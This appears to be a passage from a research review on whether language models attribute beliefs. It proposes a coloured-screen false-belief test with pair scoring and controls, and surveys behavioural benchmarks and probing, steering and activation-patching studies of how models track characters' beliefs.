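If names came through the blue-rimmed screen and not the red one, the right answer is "the tin". A second version of each story changes only Mara's position, putting her behind the blue-rimmed screen, so the right answer becomes "the box". The experimenters reset the model between the two versions so that it cannot compare them.

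Because the twins differ by only one word, most of the cues in the ordinary story, such as the stock plot, the order of the places and the number of times each is mentioned, cannot lead a model to give different answers. The question also avoids the verb "thinks". In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, only two of the models did better than chance on false-belief passages, and only when the final sentence used an explicit word about belief. Without one, they did worse than chance.

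The colour words may carry associations, since red often means "stop". Sohail and colleagues had a similar problem with rock-paper-scissors because language models favour certain moves, so they replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z. Here the coin toss deals with the problem, provided the scoring takes the toss into account.

The word "screen" may cause more trouble, because screens usually hide things. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) reports that vision-language models could learn an invented name from one example, but used such names least for objects that already had a familiar name. A model might likewise assume that every screen hides what is behind it, regardless of what it has just learned. If so, the experimenters could replace "screen" with an invented noun.

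### Scoring forty pairs

Suppose there are 40 stories, each with a red and a blue version. The model gives 80 answers, and a pair counts only if both answers are right.

A model that always says "the tin" gets 40 of the 80 answers right, or 50%, but no pairs. A model that tosses a coin for each answer also gets about 50% of the answers right, and it gets a pair right with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, so it should average 10 pairs. The probability that it gets *k* or more pairs is

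P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(40, *i*) (¼)^*i* (¾)^(40−*i*), summed over *i* from *k* to 40

where C(40, *i*) is the number of ways of choosing *i* pairs out of 40. For *k* = 15 this is about 0.054, and for *k* = 16 it is about 0.026. Sixteen is therefore the lowest score that coin tossing would reach less than 5% of the time.

A model that ignores the colours can do no better than coin tossing. If it says "the tin" with probability *q* whichever screen Mara is behind, it gets a pair right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than ¼. A model that used the colours correctly and got 90% of individual answers right would get about 0.9² = 81% of the pairs right, or 32.

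A model that always treats red as blocking and blue as letting things through, regardless of what happened in its own rounds with the cards, could score above 16 without learning anything from the self-experience phase. If red is the blocking colour in 20 of the pairs, the model gets those 20 right and the rest wrong.

Swapping the colours in half the runs exposes a model that always treats red as blocking only if the experimenters also score the two halves separately. They could require at least 9 correct pairs out of 20 in each half. This model would fail, because it would score 20 in one half and 0 in the other. A model that answered by coin toss would reach 9 in a given half about 4% of the time and in both halves about 0.17% of the time.

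The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Running one story 40 times would not meet this assumption, because a model may give the same answer each time.

### Further controls

The most basic control leaves out the self-experience phase. Without it, nothing in the prompt shows which colour blocks the name, so the model can't be expected to succeed. The control measures the model's default answer. If the model answers "the tin" for both colours without the self-experience rounds, and after them switches to "the box" only for the colour that let names through, the rounds must have caused the switch.

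The experimenters should also ask the model which colour let it name the cards. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that the model had lost track of the rounds. Lonardo and colleagues did a similar check on their dogs before testing them.

It is also useful to ask about Otto, who moved the key himself, so the correct answer is always "the box". In *Developmental Trajectories*, the 13-billion-parameter model did badly on a question of this kind. Its answers about the person who had moved the object depended on whether the other character had watched the move, which would not happen if the model tracked the two characters' beliefs separately.

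The rounds with the cards could also teach the model that anyone who has been behind the screen where it does badly gets things wrong. Fabricius dealt with the same shortcut in children by adding a third option, and the experimenters could similarly add a jar that has never held the key. With three containers, guessing would get both answers in a pair right only one time in nine.

One control replaces Mara with a small cart that fetches keys using a sensor pointed at the table. The red-rimmed or blue-rimmed screen stands between the sensor and the table while Otto moves the key, and then the cart sets off. A rule about blocked signals predicts that the cart will go to the tin if the screen blocks the signal and to the box if it does not. A mental-state account predicts the same choices for Mara, depending on whether the screen blocks her view.

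| Result | What it would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "The tin" for both colours, though the model remembers which one let names through | It does not apply what it learned to Mara | It may attribute beliefs in familiar settings, or assume that every screen hides things |
| Success in only one half of the runs | It relies on what the colour words suggest | Whether it would use its own rounds if the cue were more neutral |
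| Success with Mara in both halves | It applies to her something it learned about the screens in that run | Whether it represents what she believes or only what can get past the screen |
| Success with both Mara and the cart | A general rule about blocked signals would be enough | Whether it uses that rule for Mara too, or attributes a belief to her |
| Success with Mara but not the cart | It does something specific to people | Whether this is belief attribution or just more practice with stories about people |
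| Success with the cart but not Mara | It can use what it learned, but a story about a person gets in the way | Whether the stock false-belief plot is responsible |

A capable model will most likely succeed with both Mara and the cart, which is also the hardest result to interpret. People would presumably get both right too, and that would not show that they reason about Mara without attributing beliefs to her. The control can show that success with Mara does not require belief attribution, but it cannot show that the model succeeded without it.

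### Is text in a prompt an experience?

Povinelli and Vonk wanted to give the subject an experience it could not have predicted from its surroundings, and then find out whether it understood the nature of that experience. The card rounds meet the first requirement, since nothing in the training text can predict a coin toss. The second is harder to meet. A chimpanzee with the red bucket on its head is in the dark, and an onlooker can't tell this by looking at the bucket. In the text version, a word is either there or missing, and anyone who reads the transcript has exactly the same information as the model.

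Researchers who study introspection in language models have had to deal with this difference. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that a subject could not pass it using only cues in its input. They re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. The models had apparently relied on what the sentences were about, such as whether they described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels to remove this connection, the models' accuracy fell nearly to what they would have scored by always giving the most common label.

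By this standard, the self-experience phase fails, because everything the model learns about the screens is in its input. But a novel-setting test does not need privileged access for all of its purposes. Povinelli and Vonk's main worry was that the subject might already have learned how others behave in connection with the cue. Telling the model about the screens in a prompt addresses that worry as well as a more private way of learning would, provided that the prompt does not describe anyone else's behaviour near the screens.

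It is unclear whether the model reasons from its own case. To test this, the experimenters could give it the same eight rounds as a record of what happened to another player. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) made a similar comparison, between a model's judgements about a setting used to generate its own sentences and other models' judgements from the same text. If the model predicts Mara's behaviour equally well from either version, its accuracy does not depend on the experience having been its own.

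That is probably what would happen. *Position* (2025) argues that a language model has no lasting state of its own and that a prompt only carries earlier text forward. On this view, "you are behind the blue-rimmed screen" and "player 7 is behind the blue-rimmed screen" are two descriptions for the model to use, and only the grammar makes the first one about the model. This seems right about most prompts, but it may not be enough to rule out experience in general. The apes also had to carry something forward from one day to the next, and nobody knows in what form.

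The blindfold studies depend more on this point. Meltzoff and Brooks could argue that infants had learned what the blindfold did to their own experience, because the infants had no other source of information. A model always has another source, because it can read. Success with Mara would therefore show that the model can apply a newly learned fact about a screen to someone else's behaviour, but not that it had understood her situation by analogy with its own.

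Researchers could get closer to the original test in two ways. The first is to give the model extra training on the rounds with the cards and leave them out of the prompt, so that it has to rely on something stored in its weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model's predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that a model can have information about itself that its behaviour does not reveal. However, the same overview calls the evidence mixed. In another study, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Training could also teach a model a trick specific to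 the task, a risk that Singh and colleagues raise about such studies.

The other way is to interfere with the model's processing. The prompt would contain the card's name with screens of both colours, but for one colour the experimenters would disrupt the model's internal activity so that it could not use the name. A reader would see the same text with either screen, much as the apes' two barriers looked alike from a distance. The experimenters would have to keep the model's failed guesses out of the later prompt, because those guesses would reveal the difference between the screens.

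It is unclear whether a model would recognize the disruption as such. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes answer questions accurately about internal states that researchers have altered, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best. Singh and colleagues tried a related experiment on four open-weight models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in these trials too. They may have detected something unusual without detecting that anyone had altered their internal states.

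The lack of a true self-experience phase would not by itself show that a model cannot understand what others see. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) mentions a study of sighted and congenitally blind children, which concluded that vision helps theory of mind to develop but is not necessary. A child blind from birth could not learn anything from looking through two buckets, but can still learn that other people see and that some things block their view. Such a child presumably learns much of this from what people say. Keller and Eisenmann observe that language models learn about the world only through language. That is a reason to doubt that this test suits them, but not to conclude that they lack the concept of seeing.

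### When the training text already talks about minds

Cues are easier to invent for a language model than for any animal. The experimenter can flip a coin to give the colours new meanings in every run, so no text written beforehand can contain the answer, and the model cannot have learned how people behave behind a red rim that blocks things only in this run. In this respect, the text version meets Povinelli and Vonk's two conditions better than most of the animal experiments did.

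But only the link between colour and blocking is new, just as only the barriers were new to the apes. Training text describes people behind curtains, doors and garden walls, and what they do when they come out. It also describes dropped phone calls, lost letters and jammed radios, so a language model has more familiar rules to draw on than an ape. From any of these examples, it could learn the general rule that people act on the last news that reached them.

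Training text also includes direct statements of what people believe, such as "Mara thought the key was still in the tin". A language model has read many sentences like this, whereas a chimpanzee is never told where its rival thinks the banana is.

In Povinelli's argument, a subject can go from an observation to a mental state (*f*) and from there to an action (*g*), or straight from the observation to the action (*h*). A chimpanzee can observe the situation and the action but not the mental state, which it would have to infer. Text contains examples of all three steps. "She was out of the room, so she thought it was still in the tin" is an example of *f*. "Thinking it was in the tin, she went to fetch it from there" is an example of *g*. Stories that describe only what people do contain examples of *h*.

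For a language model, the behaviour-only account is the hypothesis that it predicts people from learned regularities in text, without representing their mental states. But a model that uses only these regularities could still infer a character's belief from the story and predict the character's action from that belief, because text contains regularities of both kinds. Showing that a model relies on what it learned from text therefore does not show that it ignores mental states.

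One premise of Povinelli's later argument also does not apply to language models. He holds that representations of mental states depend on representations of behaviour, because an animal has to infer mental states from behaviour. But a prompt can state a belief directly. If a model is told only that Mara wants the key and wrongly believes it is in the tin, it can predict where she will go without any information about what she or Otto has done.

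Ackerman's controls come close to testing *f* and *g* separately. When he asked what the teammate believed, the models nearly always gave the right answer, so they could get from the story to the belief. When he listed the players' beliefs, most of the models chose the right action, so they could get from a belief to an action. Yet when they had to choose an action directly from the story, they scored only 64.3% on the task that contrasted true and false beliefs. The models could take each step when the prompt called for it but often failed to combine them. (His seven weakest models improved little even with the beliefs listed, so for them the second step was difficult too.)

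This also shows why fluent talk about beliefs is weak evidence that a model attributes them, since it may have learned the word "thinks" as one more cue. Trott and colleagues suggest that if writers often use "X thinks P" when P is uncertain or false, a model that can estimate how likely P is could learn to associate the verb with error. They suspect that the link between what a character witnessed and what the character will do is harder to learn this way, because it may require the model to represent the whole situation and what each person in it believes. A model that had learned only the first association would use "thinks" without tracking what anyone believes.

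Povinelli's contrast therefore still applies to language models, but not with the meaning it had for chimpanzees. He distinguished what an animal can observe from what it has to infer, and in text both behaviour and belief can be stated outright. The remaining difference is between a model that responds to words about minds as it might to any other cue, and one that tracks where Mara thinks the key is separately from where it really is, and uses this to predict what she does. The coloured rims partly test this difference, because neither the rounds with the cards nor the story contains a word about belief, so a model that succeeded could not have been responding to "thinks". It might still have tracked only what got past the screen, and the cart with the sensor would not require it to do more.

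## Can the pattern of answers or the model's internal workings decide what a single test cannot?

A belief has many consequences. If Mara thinks the key is in the tin, she will go to the tin, tell anyone who asks that the key is there, and be surprised to find the tin empty. A model that predicts all this from the belief it attributes to Mara should get every answer right or, if it attributes the wrong belief, every answer wrong. A model that answers each question from a different cue could get some right and others wrong. Researchers can also record and alter what happens inside a model as it answers, in far more detail than they can with an ape. Both kinds of evidence bear on the computation behind the answers, which Hu and colleagues want tests to target.

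### Fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) take the word "theory" literally. They argue that anyone with a theory of how mental states cause behaviour should apply the same principles in every setting and be able to reason in both directions, from mental states to actions and back. In November 2024 they tested whether GPT-4o does both.

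In Muchovej and colleagues' first setting, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the real contents, what Jason believes they are, and which fruit he likes, followed by the question of which container he will open. They used all 243 combinations of contents, belief and desire. Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he does, which is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire.

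GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a rule-based model that considered beliefs, desires and distance. Always answering "the box" would agree with that model about 85% of the time, so high agreement is easy to achieve. But GPT-4o's answers fitted the model better than they fitted that simpler rule.

The second setting is a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, each lasts two hours, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every combination of beliefs and desires about the fruit has a counterpart here, so a model that uses the same principles in both settings should give matching answers. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

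| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| What Jason will do | 0.48 |
| What Jason believes, given what he did and likes | 0.78 |
| What Jason likes, given what he did and believes | 0.18 |
| What Jason both believes and likes, given what he did | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent within each setting. If it infers from Jason's choice of the later film that he likes action films, then it should also predict, when told that he likes action films, that he will choose the later one. Inferring a mental state from an action is a way of explaining the action, which is what Andrews wanted to test in chimpanzees. GPT-4o's answers fell short of the near-perfect consistency the researchers expected, and they concluded that it had no abstract or consistent theory of mind.

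The two settings are not quite equivalent, however. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance cannot watch only the action in a romantic action film. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is also a bigger sacrifice than crossing a room. A person might therefore reasonably answer differently in the two settings, but Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rule-based models, not with people. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs, which matter most for false-belief tests, carried over best between the settings.

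### Knowing that Mary does not know

For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used language models to write short stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all accepted. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till. The can has mouldy chips in it. Models are then asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question. The researchers have since extended the results to 21 models, including GPT-5.

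| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always answer that Mary is unaware of the mould, but then often predict that she will report it. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, even though the neighbour doesn't know about it.

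The first column may overstate what the models understand. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the question about awareness would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model's higher score looks more like a bias toward "no" than a better understanding of what characters know. *SimpleToM* needs true-belief controls, such as a version in which Mary opens the can before she reaches the till.

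But a preference for "no" cannot explain why the models got so many predictions wrong. When Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, GPT-4o's score on predictions rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude's from 67.0% to 96.9%. The models could use the fact that Mary was unaware when the prompt included it, but often did not otherwise. Ackerman's game had a similar result. A model that can report what Mary knows may therefore still predict her behaviour without using that information.

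Familiarity also seems to help. Several models judged behaviour better in stories about containers with misleading labels, though their scores were still low. Gu and colleagues suggest that these stories resemble a classic test that may have been in the models' training data.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried to close the gap in three smaller models. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B what the character knows raised its score on predictions from 28.9% to 63.2%, and adding a few steps of extra training raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model a worked example instead raised the score to 66.0%, but its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had helped the model track what the character knew, both scores should have risen.

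### Predicting a move and answering it

Matthew Riemer and colleagues tested whether models act on their own predictions. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), they distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it. Their simplest test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that played the same move every time. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one.

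They measured how far each player fell short of perfect play, using what they call regret. If *r*\*ₜ is the reward for the best move in round *t* and *r*ₜ is the reward the player got, the average regret over *T* rounds is

(1/*T*) Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

A player who chooses at random averages 0 points per round, while a perfect player averages 1, so random play has a regret of 1.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
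|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple program that counts past moves | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 70B predicted almost every time that its opponent would play rock, but still chose its own moves almost at random. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as a gap between knowing and doing. Llama 2 is an old model, and the gap has probably narrowed, since Sohail and colleagues found in 2026 that GPT-5 did better than people in a version of the same game.

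As with Sohail and colleagues' games, success would not show that a model attributes beliefs, since the counting program does well without representing any. Riemer and colleagues accept this. They define theory of mind by what an agent can do, and think it makes no practical difference whether the agent has a model of other minds. But Povinelli's question is whether the agent has such a model.

### Do newer models' answers fit together?

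People can usually recall both what someone thinks now and what that person used to think. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, asked six models about conversations in which someone's belief changes. In one, Alex assumes a restaurant takes same-day bookings until he learns it needs 24 hours' notice. The models could usually identify the current belief but did much worse on the earlier belief. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the human tendency to give recent information too much weight. A model that only retrieved the latest statement about Alex and bookings would show the same pattern.

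Newer models have a different problem with consistency. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about what one person thinks another thinks, with up to five people in the chain. Each step in the chain depends on a different event in the story, which is not true of many older questions. In an older question, Amy, Ben and Carol might all watch together as a cake is moved, so anyone who knows where the cake went can say where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is.

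Without extended reasoning, the models averaged 73.5% on questions about what one person believes and 20.0% on questions about four nested beliefs. People who could not reread the stories scored 58.3% and 6.7%, so the models' low scores on the nested questions are not evidence against belief attribution. The effect of the answer format is more informative. When You and colleagues gave the models seven options instead of an open question, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the same 900 questions rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55.4% to 58.3%.

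Answer options help anyone who can eliminate wrong answers, but Claude should not have needed so much help if it had already worked out what each person believed. It may have worked out the beliefs only when it had options to compare, or it may have found the answer without working them out, and its scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Reading a model's activity

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record all these numbers. But as Keller and Eisenmann explain, we can know the hardware and the mathematics without knowing what procedure the model has learned.

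One way to find out what the numbers contain is to train a probe, which is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict some fact about the text. If **x** is the activity of one attention head, the probe calculates

*ŷ* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until *ŷ* is close to 1 when the fact holds and close to 0 when it does not. If the probe also works on new stories, the head's activity contains information about that fact in a simple form.

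Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, applied probes to Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk," and trained one probe to predict whether it was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

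Many heads contained information about whether the statement was true. Most contained nothing the probe could use to tell whether Noor believed it, but with a group of heads in the middle layers, the probe identified her belief correctly more than 80% of the time. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for a model given videos of a simple grid world, so the finding is not limited to written stories.

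### Changing it

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) explains that probing reveals correlations, but finding the cause of an answer requires a causal intervention. This means changing the model's activity and seeing whether the answer changes.

Zhu and colleagues did this by pushing the activity of selected heads in the directions their probes had found. They tried it on Mistral and DeepSeek-LLM-7B and asked both models what the main character believed. A story counts in the last column only if the model got both versions right.

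| Model and push | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no push | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no push | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

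Pushing Mistral towards "the character believes this" had no more effect than pushing it in a random direction, even though the probe could read the character's belief well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about what was really true masked the effect. Pushing towards a false belief did change the answers, which is evidence that Mistral uses something along that direction.

The push affected the two models differently. A model that gets exactly one version of a story right has usually given the same answer whether or not the character saw the change, though this is approximate because some answers were invalid. Based on the percentages in the table, Mistral got exactly one version right in about 66% of stories before the push and 35% after it, so it became more sensitive to what the character had seen. For DeepSeek, the share rose from about 46% to 61%. The push seems to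 have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, whatever the character had seen.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction they had found with belief questions to other kinds of question. Mistral's rate of answering both versions correctly rose from 26% to 33% when it had to predict an action, and from 16% to 22% when it had to infer a belief from an action. These gains are small, but a cue specific to belief questions would not produce them.

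*Mechanist* (2026) reports that models develop two separable groups of attention heads for two belief states. Adjusting these heads steered models towards the state a question required and made fewer than 2% of correct answers wrong. The heads emerged gradually during the main phase of training, so the models seem to have acquired them by predicting text.

### How a model looks up what Mara believes

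Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a whole procedure inside three open-weight models in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Their stories are simpler than the usual false-belief story because each character acts on a different object and nobody moves anything afterwards. With Mara and Otto as the characters, one story would read: "Mara takes a tin and fills it with keys. Then Otto takes a box and fills it with coins." The question is what Otto believes the box contains.

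In Llama-3-70B, the model they studied most closely, the procedure works like this:

1. The model gives each character, container and kind of contents a marker for its place in the order. Mara, the tin and the keys are each first of their kind, and Otto, the box and the coins are each second.
2. At the word "coins", it stores copies of the markers for Otto and the box together with the marker for the coins. It does the same at "keys" with the markers for Mara and the tin.
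3. When it reads the question, it brings copies of the markers for Otto and the box to the last token. It uses them to find the matching set, from which it retrieves "second contents". This is the binding lookback.
4. It then uses "second contents" to find the word "coins" and answers with it. This is the answer lookback.

Prakash and colleagues tested this by running the model on two stories and copying activity from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. Suppose the other story introduces Otto first and has him fill his box with buttons. The table shows what happens to the original answer, "coins", when the researchers replace the activity at the last token.

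| Where they replace the activity | New answer | What they have copied |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 34 to 52 | keys | The marker "first contents", which points to the keys in the original story |
| After layer 56 | buttons | The answer itself |

The answer "keys" is wrong for both stories, so copying a finished answer could not have produced it, but copying a pointer to the first contents would. Across 80 pairs of stories, the results consistently matched these predictions.

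The last part of the procedure deals with what one character can see. When the question is what Mara believes the box contains, the right answer is "unknown" if the story doesn't say whether she can observe Otto's actions, and "coins" if it adds a sentence saying she can. The model creates another marker at the added sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about Otto. Replacing the activity at that sentence with activity from a story in which Mara can observe Otto changed the answer from "unknown" to the contents. Prakash and colleagues think that the marker retrieves Otto's place in the order, but stories with only two characters cannot confirm this.

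### A belief or a record of events?

Povinelli could always propose that a chimpanzee goes directly from what it observes to a prediction, because experimenters can see only what it observes and how it responds. With a language model, researchers can test whether the prediction depends on an intermediate state by changing that state while keeping the story the same. If the prediction changes, it depended on that state, but researchers still would not know what the state represents.

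The markers that Prakash and colleagues found link a character to a container and its contents. They could represent what Otto believes, or just what Otto did. A useful control would be to ask the model what Otto put in the box, since that question does not mention belief. If the model uses the same markers to answer it, they probably record who did what, and the model uses that record to answer questions about belief. This would not rule out belief attribution, because people also have to remember who did what to work out what others believe. But the markers alone would not be evidence for it.

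The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, so the models did not have to know this already, just as Ackerman's models did not have to discover what leaving the room does. Because nothing in the stories moves, the characters are sometimes ignorant but never mistaken. Characters can be mistaken in BigToM, the collection that includes the story of Noor and the milk, and Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also works there.

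The probes have the same problem. The two versions of Noor's story differ only in whether she "sees" or "does not see" the swap. Zhu and colleagues found that the words that most influenced their belief directions described what the character wanted and did at first, what changed, and whether the character saw the change. The model's internal state could represent either that Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk or that oat milk was in the pitcher when she last looked.

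Like Yi and colleagues, You and colleagues had a language model turn each story into a list of records, which an ordinary program then used to answer the questions. Their records show who received each piece of information, who knew they had received it, and whose own belief changed. On 90 questions with up to five people in the chain, the program answered correctly whenever the records were correct.

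The records are labeled as beliefs, but the program would work just as well if the label were "last news received". The researchers also examined how two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, answer such questions without the program. Preventing the model from looking back at the paragraph with the deciding event made a correct answer less likely, typically by a factor of about 18 million for Gemma and 180,000 for Qwen3. Hiding the paragraphs relevant only to earlier steps in the chain had little effect. The answers depend on the right event, but this would be true whether the models inferred a belief from it or simply looked it up.

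### One state for sight, hearsay and inference

People form beliefs in many ways, and a belief has the same consequences however it was formed. To show that a model represents beliefs and not just events, researchers could look for a single internal state that can also arise in many ways and has the same effects each time. In each of these stories, the key is in the tin but Mara thinks it is in the box.

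| How Mara forms the belief | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sight | Mara watches Otto put the key in the box and leaves. He then moves it back to the tin. |
| Hearsay | Otto phones Mara and tells her, falsely, that he has moved the key to the box. |
| Inference | Mara knows that the key is in one of the two. She shakes the tin and hears nothing, because Otto has wrapped the key in cloth. |

The researchers would find the state in the sight story and copy it into a story in which Mara thinks the key is in the tin. They would ask where she will look, what she will tell a friend who needs the key, and whether finding the box empty would surprise her. If all three answers changed as though she believed the key was in the box, and the model still answered that the key was really in the tin, the state would be functioning as a representation of Mara's belief. They would repeat this with the states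 from the hearsay and inference stories.

The inference story is the most useful, because nobody in it puts the key in the box or mentions it being there. A record of where Mara last saw or heard of the key would not include the box, so the model would have to work out what she concludes. In another informative story, Otto would make the same phone call, but Mara would know he is joking and not believe him. An internal state that tracks what she believes should differ between the two phone-call stories, while one that tracks only what she has heard should be the same.

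The model should also combine the state with what Mara wants. If she wants to avoid the key, the model should predict that she will stay away from the box, even though her belief about the key has not changed.

This is close to Whiten's idea of an intervening variable, with the advantage that researchers can look for it directly. Povinelli could still call it a very general behavioural abstraction. But if a state responds to sight, hearsay and inference, combines with desires, and governs predictions of both what people do and what they say, it is hard to see what more it would have to do to count as a representation of belief.

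The existing evidence falls well short of this. Zhu and colleagues found a direction that affected several kinds of answer, but in the stories they used, a character's beliefs depended only on what that character saw. Prakash and colleagues traced the procedure in more detail, but for only one kind of question.

### Would the same state turn up elsewhere?

Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a known problem in which changing part of a model's activity affects the answer through a normally dormant pathway, leading researchers to credit that part with a function it does not usually have. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adds that patching results depend on which prompts researchers compare and how they measure the effect. Prakash and colleagues partly guard against the first problem by predicting specific wrong answers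 in advance. A dormant pathway could easily disrupt an answer, but would be less likely to produce "keys" in nearly every case.

Their markers also suit stories with two characters, two containers and two kinds of contents, where "first" and "second" are enough to tell everything apart. A longer story with interruptions, lies and changes of mind might need a different procedure. The 80 pairs came from stories the model had answered correctly, so the procedure may not explain its mistakes.

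You and colleagues found that changing only the answer format can change what a model relies on. Hiding the paragraph with the deciding event affected Gemma and Qwen3 much less when they chose from seven options than when they gave an open answer. With the seven options, it had very little effect on Qwen3 for chains of five people. The models seem to have chosen partly by elimination. If a model can use different methods to answer the same question about the same story, finding a representation of belief in one format does not show that the model uses it in another.

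These checks were possible only on open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose far more than Gemma's or Qwen3's when the models were given options, but outsiders cannot record Claude's internal activity to find out why.
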